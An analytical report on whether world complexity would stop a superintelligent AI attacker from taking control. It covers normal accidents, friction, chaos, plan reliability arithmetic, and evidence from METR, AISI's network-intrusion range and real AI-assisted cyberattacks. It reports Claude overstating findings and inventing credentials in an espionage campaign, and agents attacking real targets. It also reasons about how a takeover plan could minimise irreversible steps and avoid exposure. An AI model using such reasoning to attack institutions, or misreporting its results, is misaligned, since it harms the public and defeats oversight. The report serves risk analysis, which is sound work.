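# Whether AI-Assisted Defense Offsets a Superintelligent Attacker's Advantage in Managing Complexity

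## What is the argument that complexity protects people from a superintelligent attacker?

A superintelligent attacker is a hostile AI system far better than any human at planning, prediction and technical work. Nobody has built one. Those who think one would succeed mostly point to its skill. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take control of crucial resources and institutions. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the threat as systems able to carry out their plans, either unnoticed or through superior skill and power.

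One argument grants that a superintelligent attacker would be highly skilled but doubts that it could carry out its plan. Large undertakings with many linked parts go wrong in ways their planners didn't foresee, and taking power from all of humanity would be a very large undertaking. The world's complexity might therefore protect people even from an attacker much smarter than they are. But the power grids, banks and governments that would have to stop the attacker also have many linked parts, so they can fail in unforeseen ways too. Few people have written about whether defenders with their own AI could manage complexity well enough to hold off an attacker that manages it better.

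The reply draws on two older ideas, a sociologist's theory of industrial accidents and a Prussian soldier's account of why war plans go wrong.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow criticized the standard engineering approach to safety, which is to add more warnings and safeguards. He started from the premise, restated in his later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes, so designers add redundancies, buffers and alarms. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or training manual anticipated, defeating the safeguards and confusing the staff. If disturbances also travel fast from part to part, the result is a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. Perrow called this a normal accident,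 or system accident. By "normal" he meant that the possibility of such accidents is an inescapable part of the system, though he stressed that they are rare.

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. Perrow's signs of it include parts packed close together, feedback loops, controls that interact, instruments that give only indirect information, and common-mode connections, which can cause several safeguards to fail at once from one shared cause (common-mode failure). He called systems without these features linear.

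Coupling is how quickly and reliably a disturbance in one part of a system reaches others. Perrow wrote that in a tightly coupled system "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". Slack is spare time, stock, capacity or staff that lets a system absorb a disturbance. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method achieves the goal.

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of system:

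| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A dam | A nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | A university |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened, even if they can't stop it from bringing down other parts. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, which people there tend to value, but a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant also has unexpected interactions, but it lacks a university's flexibility to recover from them.

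That combination also makes it hard to decide who should be in control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole, but complex interactions require local control, because only the people close to the machinery can make sense of odd combinations of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, and he thought society should scale back or abandon some of the systems in the dangerous corner of the table.

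### Three Mile Island

The founding case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, it began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when a fault in the non-nuclear part of one of the plant's two units stopped the main feedwater pumps. Those pumps supply the steam generators with water, and the generators remove heat from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have.

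An emergency feedwater supply existed for this situation, but a valve on each of its two lines was closed. Each valve had a warning light. A maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other, so eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves.

Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had meanwhile risen, and a relief valve opened to bring it down but then stuck open. The operators concluded from a light on the control panel that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Cooling water drained out of the reactor for more than two hours.

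The plant still had a defence in high-pressure injection, an emergency system that came on automatically and forced water into the reactor. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Their training had conditioned them to keep that level within limits, so they cut back the injection when the level was high. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, though the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

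Perrow counted four failures: the feedwater fault, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Other investigators named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the staff had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider their error a fundamental cause. The staff had correct but misleading readings, and they followed their training.

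### Friction, and Elkus's case against the mastermind

Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accumulated mishaps, errors and resistance that make military action harder in practice than on paper. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) disputes the view of American officers and analysts who expected sensors and computers to eliminate the fog of war. He found that the winning side in the 1991 Gulf War, despite its advanced weapons, met about as much friction as the German army did when it conquered France in May 1940. He concluded that friction is inherent in combat and that better technology is unlikely to remove it.

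This gives some reason to hope that friction would also hamper a machine's plans, but an attacker can suffer plenty of friction and still win if the other side suffers more. Friction was at full strength in both of Watts's cases, yet France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991 were quickly defeated. His working hypothesis also treats technological advantage as relative, in that it adds to its owner's options or reduces the opponent's.

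Adam Elkus (2023) brought the idea of friction into the debate about AI takeover in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay for the magazine The New Atlantis. He criticizes a familiar scenario in which an AI without a body gets its way through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, using a network of human intermediaries. Such an AI depends on people for every physical act. Elkus objects that friction in these stories hinders only humans and never the AI, whose accomplices do as it wants.

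Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and in secret, and pushed his policy and military advisers aside. He wanted three things from his secret services: intelligence for the invasion, collaborators who could help during it, and political unrest to weaken the Ukrainian government from within. All three depended on other people's reports and work, and nobody around him could contradict him. Informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and Putin heard what he wanted to hear. Elkus also blames bad military planning, false beliefs about whether Ukrainians would fight, and bad luck. But he considers Putin's isolation most important, because a planner cut off from the action will probably discover the deception too late.

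This example applies most strongly to an AI attacker that must hire or trick strangers, since strangers cheat. Elkus describes people already cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to set off price surges in the companies' software, and the trade in fake clicks and fake users distorts the metrics of the digital economy. The example is weaker against an attacker that can check reports against its own sensors or do much of the work without human helpers. Such an attacker also need not rely on frightened subordinates, as a dictator does.

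Elkus argues that people are cunning, hard to control and unpredictable in large numbers. He grants that none of these points "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios, but he objects that human selfishness and irrationality only ever help the machine in those scenarios.

### The argument in premises

Elkus writes about friction and never mentions Perrow. Putting the two together gives a stronger argument than either supplies alone, since friction comes largely from other people, while a normal accident can happen among people who all want the same thing. Reconstructed, the argument runs like this:

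1. Undertakings that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled are prone to failures that nobody involved foresees, and extra safeguards do not remove the danger.
2. A plan to take control from humanity would be interactively complex. It would involve many people, machines and institutions, most of which the attacker could observe only indirectly.
3. The plan would also be tightly coupled. Its steps would have to follow each other closely, because a half-finished takeover invites discovery and resistance.
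4. Greater intelligence makes such failures less frequent but cannot abolish them, because they arise from the structure of the undertaking and from what other people do.
5. A breakdown partway through would give people the chance to notice the attack and stop it.
6. So even a superintelligent attacker's plan would probably fail.

The opening premise is Perrow's. Elkus argues in print that the attacker would depend on unpredictable people and that intelligence is of limited use in dealing with them. The claims that a takeover would be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense and that a breakdown would give defenders their chance are this report's reconstruction, as is the way the parts are combined into one argument.

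Two earlier papers apply Perrow's theory to accidents in ordinary deployed AI systems, though neither considers a hostile plan failing in the same way. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI systems are opaque, fast and often tightly coupled, and so may be even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling. They judged the systems of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few developers fed one model's output into another, and they expected later systems to be both, like nuclear plants. They added that AI is easily available, which spreads the points of failure across the globe, and incomplete, in that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail outside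 the conditions of its training. Both papers give the optimist some support, since an attacker built from such systems would carry the same liabilities into its own operations.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "prone to failure" to "would probably fail". Perrow's accidents are inevitable only in a system that runs for long enough. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite an objection from the accident literature that inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the wait for an accident is longer than the system's working life. A takeover plan has to work only once, unlike a nuclear plant, which has to run for decades. An optimist can answer that an untried plan that can't be rehearsed in the real world should fail far more readily than a plant with years of operating experience. That seems right, but Perrow's theory doesn't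 include a failure rate for first attempts.

Whether a system is complex depends partly on who is operating it. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's theory, says that complexity in his sense exists when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. A chain of effects that baffled the night shift at Three Mile Island might be plain to a better mind with the same readings, and the system would then be closer to linear for that mind. How much of the world's complexity would disappear in this way depends on the limits of prediction, which may be severe.

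Some safety researchers doubt that disasters are so hard to foresee, even for people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it a misconception that Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the Challenger explosion were freak accidents caused by inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the systems-safety school of engineering, finds Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what good design can achieve. Kroll and colleagues are not concerned with superintelligent attackers and reject speculation about hypothetical future AI. But if they are right about past disasters, an attacker that acted on its own warnings would avoid many of the failures that the optimist is counting on, while human institutions would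 go on ignoring theirs.

Finally, the argument leaves open how much harm a failed plan could do. Putin's plan for a quick collapse of Ukraine failed, but a large war followed. An attack that breaks down halfway may give defenders time to respond and still leave them with a wrecked power system.

### The mirror objection

If all the premises hold, they hold for the defenders too. To stop an attack, people would rely on electricity, communications, payment systems and governments, which can also fail in ways that nobody foresees.

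A hypothetical but ordinary example is an operator that runs the high-voltage electricity network for a region of several million people. Its control room has to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second. When a line drops out, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines, and if those overload and disconnect, the power shifts again. The staff monitor the network through instruments and software. They depend on telephone and data links, which need electricity, and on power stations whose fuel supply may need it as well. In Perrow's terms, the operator has feedback loops, indirect information and very little slack. A superintelligent attacker would only have to find two or three small faults that combine badly in this already intricate system, which would not require building anything as intricate as a takeover machine.

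No one seems to have published the objection in this form, but it can be built from Perrow's work. He named banking and financial systems among those his theory covers and included power grids on his chart of systems. Governments also qualify, judging by his account of work by the sociologist Lee Clarke. After dioxins contaminated an 18-story government building in Binghamton, New York, the agencies and companies involved fought over what had caused it, how to define the risk, who was responsible and who would control the cleanup. The original accident was simple, but the response to it failed in a cascade of its own.

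Perrow also takes reassurance from what happened when the year 2000 arrived. Computers that could not handle the date failed in cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and numerous power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited the huge repair effort beforehand, and also concluded that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. A single plant or network may be tightly coupled inside but only loosely tied to its neighbours, with alternative paths that no engineer planned. If so, an attacker who brought down the grid operator's network would not automatically bring down everything else.

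The comparison is flawed because nobody was trying to make the date failures combine. Perrow's remarks on Bhopal show why this matters. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in that Indian city killed thousands, and the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because a disaster on that scale also takes the right wind, a crowd nearby and no warning, and these rarely occur together by accident. An attacker can wait until they do. Perrow was writing about accidents, so applying his point to attackers is an inference, but it makes the rarity of such disasters much less reassuring.

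### The proposed rescue and two rival answers

The obvious way to defend this argument is to give the defenders AI as well. Elkus makes a version of this point about machine-made misinformation, arguing that the machines would face humans who have machines "of similar or potentially greater" power to deceive. An AI-assisted defender, in this sense, is a human institution that uses AI to protect itself and keeps authority over the decisions. The grid operator, for example, might use AI to search for dangerous combinations of faults before they happen, recognise them as they begin, and advise on where to add slack.

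Perrow thought that no organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, because the people with the overview lacked local understanding and vice versa. An AI that followed every substation closely and the whole network at the same time might ease this problem, though nobody has shown that it would. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, a magazine essay that applies Perrow to organisations, makes the related argument that AI is most dangerous inside a centralised, tightly coupled organisation but can also help an organisation to decentralise.

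Maas was more doubtful. At the end of his paper he asks whether new generations of AI might serve as reliable monitoring and fail-safe systems after all, but remarks that so far "the error always gets through." Monitors and automatic tripwires are themselves interacting parts, which can fail quietly and make a fault harder to locate. People also tend to trust automated safety systems too much and take larger risks because of them. Williams and Yampolskiy add that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to deal with than one that gives a misleading explanation. They cite two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the confusion. Bianchi and colleagues suggest one way to limit the damage, which is to require confirmation before an AI's command takes effect. This loosens the coupling but takes time, and a grid operator has little time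 in an emergency.

Elkus's phrase also assumes that the two sides' machines are about equally good. The hard case is when they are not. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the attacker's AI and the AI that the defenders can use, and a superintelligent attacker has, almost by definition, a large gap in its favour. The defenders also need trusted AI, meaning AI that its users have good grounds to believe will not work against them. A highly capable system may not meet that condition, and a monitor that secretly helped the attacker would be worse than no monitor.

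This leaves two rival answers, neither of which has been fully stated in print. One is that capable and trusted AI would let defenders simulate, monitor and add slack to their institutions well enough to offset the attacker's greater skill. The grid operator would need to find the worst combinations first and keep enough slack to survive the ones it misses, while the attacker struggled with the friction of its own plan. It could do this without understanding its network as well as the attacker does. The other answer is that the capability gap would be decisive. The attacker would understand the network better than the people who run it, so each interaction they had overlooked would be a route in, and any AI they added for protection would create more such interactions.

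## How well can a superior AI keep a complex plan on course?

Both answers depend on how much further ahead a superior AI could predict events than people can, and on what it could do once events departed from its plan. There is no superintelligent attacker to test, so researchers have to derive the upper limit on these abilities from physics and decision theory, and take their evidence from AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

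### The pinball calculation

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) tries to establish a limit that no amount of intelligence could overcome. He simplifies the game to three disks of radius 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to launch the ball so that it bounces among the disks for as long as possible.

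Two balls launched on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart strike the disk at slightly different angles because its surface is curved. The angles differ by at least *d/R*, where *R* is the radius of the disk. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2*d/R*. When they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least (2*L/R*) × *d* apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2*L/R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5 to the power *N*.

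Over twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows by a factor of about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics rules out starting with a much smaller error, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the forecast then fails after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game for more than 12 bounces, whatever their intelligence, computer or launching machine.

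Even small progress towards that ceiling takes large gains in precision. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine more. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that this pattern holds for chaotic systems in general. Uncertainty in these systems grows exponentially with time, so better starting measurements extend predictions only logarithmically.

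The prediction horizon of a system is how far ahead someone can forecast its behaviour better than by a simple rule of thumb. For the weather, Heninger and Johnson put it at about ten days. Beyond that, large simulations do worse than the historical averages for the same place. But horizons can lengthen. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association, reports that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Meteorologists needed about forty years and a vast increase in computing power to gain those four days. A superior AI might gain several more, which could be useful, but it would still be far from predicting next year's weather.

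### From disks to people

The pinball calculation is sound given its assumptions, but its implications for people are much less clear. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. It is an open question whether a whole brain magnifies atom-sized uncertainty into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person.

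An attacker may not need that kind of control. Heninger and Johnson point out that in simpler chaotic systems the statistics are predictable even when the exact path isn't. Someone who wants one official out of a thousand to accept a bribe needs to know roughly how many would accept, and can find out which ones by asking, at some risk. Insurers and advertisers already profit from this sort of knowledge.

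The statistics can also fail. Some chaotic systems drift, so past frequencies stop being a guide to future ones, and some can settle into several different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Heninger and Johnson describe both as properties of physical systems, but a society under attack plausibly has them too. Ukrainians' behaviour in peacetime was a poor guide to how they behaved after Russian troops invaded. A takeover attempt would have no precedent, so the attacker's statistics would be least reliable during the attempt, when it would need them most.

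Institutions are harder still to compare with a pinball table. Applying the calculation to a ministry or a grid operator would require measuring how fast small uncertainties grow there, which nobody seems to have done. Nothing on Heninger's table pushes a straying ball back towards its expected path, whereas organisations are full of such corrections. Accountants catch wrong figures. Grid staff adjust the output of power stations all day, so an unexpected change in demand at noon has usually left no trace by one o'clock. These corrections make an institution more predictable than its individual members. They fail in normal accidents, and an attacker's forecasts would probably be worst there.

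The limit is also measured in bounces rather than hours. If the political equivalent of a bounce takes a month, twelve of them take a year, which might be ample time for an attack. A low limit on prediction protects people only if the attacker's plan requires predicting beyond it.

### Why people can plan at all

A common reply to the argument from chaos is that humans live in the same unpredictable world and have still built continental power grids and landed on the Moon, which they could not have done if chaos made long plans impossible. Chaos would prevent a superior AI from doing much more than humans have done only if humans had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. There is no obvious reason to believe this, and the steady improvement in weather forecasts is evidence against it.

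The reply refutes the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible, but it is less convincing as evidence that a takeover would be easy. The engineers of the Moon programme could test their rockets, delay a launch and ask thousands of colleagues for help, and they had no opponent trying to stop them. War is a closer comparison, and long plans have a poor record in war. Optimists can still make the more modest claim that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) defend a version of this claim in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*.

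### Steering instead of forecasting

Chaos limits what a planner can foresee from the start, but frequent correction makes most of that foresight unnecessary. Heninger's player can't touch the ball after launching it. Suppose instead that the player could correct the ball's course after every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball bouncing among the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

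In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann expected people to control the weather within a few decades. Spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice would change how much sunlight it reflected, and so alter the local climate. Hurricanes might be "corrected or at least depressed". He thought this would take an investment comparable to building the railways. He considered the main difficulty to be predicting the effects in detail, but believed atmospheric science was rapidly approaching that ability.

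Seventy years later, nobody steers hurricanes. A push that moves chaotic weather off one unpredictable path usually moves it onto another. Physicists have learned to steady some chaotic systems in the laboratory with small, well-timed nudges, but they have to know the system closely, observe it continuously and keep nudging. Von Neumann's caveat therefore matters as much as his optimism, because a controller that can do without long-range forecasts still has to know what its next action will do.

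How much this helps an attacker depends on where it is working. Inside the grid operator's computers, it might see the effect of each action in milliseconds and correct any error at once. If it relied on human accomplices, it would wait days for their reports, which might be as false as the ones Putin received in 2022.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, worked out mathematically when short-range forecasts can substitute for long-range ones. An earlier draft of the paper (Millner and Heyen 2018) describes the model in detail. In every period, a decision-maker chooses a number, such as a tax rate or a factory's output. The best choice changes from period to period, and the decision-maker loses more the further the choice is from the best one. The decision-maker also loses by changing the choice, and loses more from one big change than from several small ones that add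 up to the same amount. Each period brings new forecasts of all future periods, and their accuracy may vary with how far ahead those periods are.

If a decision-maker can change course without penalty, only the shortest forecast matters, because they can wait until each period is about to begin and then choose what looks best for it. A penalty for changing course gives them a reason to start moving early, so longer forecasts gain value, though sometimes surprisingly little. Even when the penalty is so large that the decision-maker follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best choice, short forecasts can be much more useful than long ones. This can be true even when the distant future is highly uncertain and the decision-maker cares about it a great deal.

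Their model suggests that a plan can reach far beyond the planner's prediction horizon, which is somewhat encouraging for a capable attacker. But the model's assumptions favour the planner in two ways. First, the best choice in each period doesn't depend on what the decision-maker has done before. That may be acceptable for a tax authority, but an attacker faces people who change their behaviour as soon as they suspect something. Second, mistakes are never fatal. They cause some loss, but the decision-maker can correct them in the next period. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts such flexible decisions with those of farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. Farmers therefore need reliable long forecasts, and so does an attacker whenever it takes a step it can't reverse.

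### Choosing a plan that needs little foresight

Heninger addresses the objection that some people become very good at pinball even though it is so unpredictable. He explains that professional players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the part of the table where his calculation applies. He takes this to support his case, since even experts can't play the chaotic region well. But points decide the game, and experts score plenty of them by avoiding that region.

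A superior planner would presumably do the same. Among the plans that might achieve its aim, it would pick one that depended on as few unpredictable events as possible. It would rather rely on machines it could inspect than on people it would have to persuade, and it would prefer a plan with several acceptable outcomes to one with a single target.

This moves the disagreement to whether such a plan exists for something as large as taking control from humanity. A pinball table has a ramp because its designer put one there, and the world may have no equivalent. The optimist has to believe that every route to control passes through something that is hard both to predict and to control. That is hard to show because the claim covers every possible plan, including ones no human has thought of. The pessimist needs only one route but hasn't produced one that anyone could check, and describing a plan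 in an essay doesn't reveal where it would fail.

Heninger notes in a footnote that some pinball ramps release extra balls after the player has used them a few times. He guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back, because the experts' way of playing is dull. Defenders might use the same idea. If an attack depends on a quiet, regular part of an institution, making that part less regular, for example by varying who approves what, would keep the attacker from predicting as far ahead, but it would also make the institution harder for its own staff to run.

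### A plan of twenty steps

Small chances of failure add up over a long plan if the planner can't correct errors along the way. If a plan has 20 steps that must all work, and each independently has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a 36% chance of working (0.95^20). Raising each step's chance to 99% raises the plan's chance to 82%.

The weaker planner does better if it can retry each failed step once. This assumes that the planner notices the failure, that nobody else does, and that the retry has the same 95% chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 times. The whole plan succeeds 95% of the time, well ahead of the better planner without retries.

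| Chance that each attempt works | 20 steps, no retries | 20 steps, one retry each | 100 steps, no retries | 100 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 37% | 99% |

A planner that gets one step in ten wrong but can retry each failed step once does as well as a planner that gets one in a hundred wrong and can't retry. Skill at noticing and repairing errors can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in foresight. This skill is nearly essential for long plans, because without retries even the the planner that gets one step in a hundred wrong fails at a 100-step plan nearly two times out of three.

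An attacker has more trouble retrying a failed step than an engineer does, because the failure may expose the plan. If half of all failures expose it, and exposure ends the attack, then for the planner with a 95% success rate per step, the chance of completing 20 steps falls from 95% to 59%. The chance falls by the same amount if no failure exposes the plan but the attacker overlooks half of its failures. Secrecy also makes failures easier to overlook, because the usual way to check whether a step worked is to ask people or go and look, and both leave traces.

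Some steps also allow only one attempt. Once an attacker has switched off the regional grid, everybody knows something is wrong, and the operator will close the opening the attacker used. If five of the 20 steps are like this and the attacker can retry the other 15, the 95% planner succeeds in 75% of cases. A sensible attacker would therefore keep irreversible steps few and leave them until late. It might also rehearse them on a copy of the target, which would let it retry some of them if the copy behaved like the original.

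The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In complex systems they don't, which is why the accidents Perrow describes happen. Two steps that each go as planned may still interfere with each other. A false belief about the target may spoil several steps at once, and retrying them won't help because they will fail again for the same reason. Dependence can also help the attacker, because a planner with an accurate picture of the target will tend to get many steps right together. The percentages therefore don't forecast any real attack, but they suggest that complexity protects people best where the attacker cannot see its mistakes, cannot hide them or cannot try again.

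### How long present systems stay on course

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a system can work without going off course. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a human expert typically needs. This is unrelated to the prediction horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best systems then, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, an explanation that fits the arithmetic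 of retries well.

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models reliably. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The estimate is reliable only if the set includes enough tasks that are hard for the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

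The results have also become sensitive to how METR analyses them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. An error of that size is minor compared with a trend of repeated doubling, but it matters more when judging whether a particular model can sustain a particular plan.

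For a complex plan, the differences between kinds of task may matter more than the exact number of hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A takeover plan would mix many kinds of work, and a system that excelled at software could still get stuck on whatever it did worst, unless it found people or other machines to do that part. The time a task takes a human also isn't always a good guide to its difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a job in its own set of paid programming jobs, which ought to reflect the hours the job takes, didn't correlate with a model's success.

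A 50% horizon also falls far short of the reliability an attacker with one chance would need to carry out a long plan. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a system with a 16-hour horizon failed at a constant rate per hour of work. It would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about 70 minutes, and it would complete a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, roughly once in a thousand attempts. METR fits a different curve, and an attacker could divide the work into short pieces and check each one, so the real figures might be much better.

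### A network with nobody defending it

For a test closer to an attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an intruder has to complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time. No model could solve any of those puzzles before April 2025.

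The later result comes from a weaker source. TokenFeed's unsigned article *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. With only ten attempts, chance alone could account for the difference between three successes and six.

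Taken at face value, though, the two results show how small gains in reliability compound over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96% per step, after any corrections the model made along the way. Finishing 6 times in 10 would require about 98%, so a gain of two percentage points per step would double the chance of taking the whole network. An AI that fails at a long plan most of the time may therefore need only a small improvement to succeed most of the time.

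Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* cites AISI's own caveats that the test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that setting off an alert had no consequences. In terms of the twenty-step plan, the model could fail at a step, learn from the failure and try again for as long as its budget lasted. On a defended network, some of those failures would have prompted an investigation. The results are good evidence that AI can keep a long technical plan on course when nobody is defending against it, but they give much less guidance about the regional grid operator, whose staff would be watching at least some of the time.

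### Attacks on real targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that the company judged to be backed by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations worldwide. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

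Claude's errors in that campaign were especially damaging because they misinformed the attackers, much as Putin's spies misinformed him. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. When a step fails but the system reports success, nobody knows to retry it, and later steps rely on a result that doesn't exist. The human operators had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

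This evidence has limits. The model is now about a year old, which is a long time in this field, and better models may catch more of their own mistakes. The attackers were also using a service that Anthropic runs and can monitor, and Anthropic detected them and closed their accounts. An attacker running its own model on its own computers would not have had that weakness. The evidence also comes from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't check most of it.

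Agents sometimes succeed against real organisations without a human attacker directing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The following month, AISI reported a less successful case from a set of 122 runs on the live internet. An agent's malicious code was rejected by a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a shared software project.

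One rejection can't show how often such attempts would fail. It does show an obstacle that the simulated network lacked, because the step depended on the judgement of someone the AI did not control. The maintainer could block that part of a wider plan without foreseeing or understanding the rest. A more capable system might have written code that passed the review, or tried one project after another until a tired maintainer let something through. But after every refusal, one more person would have seen the code and could warn other maintainers.

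## Does complexity burden attackers and defenders in the same way?

Even if the regional grid operator and its attacker had equally good AI, complexity could hamper one more than the other because they have different jobs. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* disputes the common view that cyberspace favours attackers. In a summary of the article for ISSF, an international security forum, she traces any advantage to how skilfully each side manages complex technology and how complex its goals are. A Belfer Center brief on the same work attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. If both sides are equally skilled, the difference in goals matters most.

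*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then examines how AI might change each. It finds no single answer. Most of the arguments are about computer networks, but many apply to any institution under attack.

### The attacker's simpler job

The operator must protect its whole network all year. It installed its equipment over several decades, and some of the engineers who understood the oldest parts have retired. The attacker can pick one weak substation and ignore the rest. It can wait for a cold week in winter, or break in first and choose a goal after looking around. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that exploiting an existing weakness typically takes less coordination and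 planning than defending everything. An attack on one institution can therefore be far simpler than the takeover plan that the optimist expects to fail.

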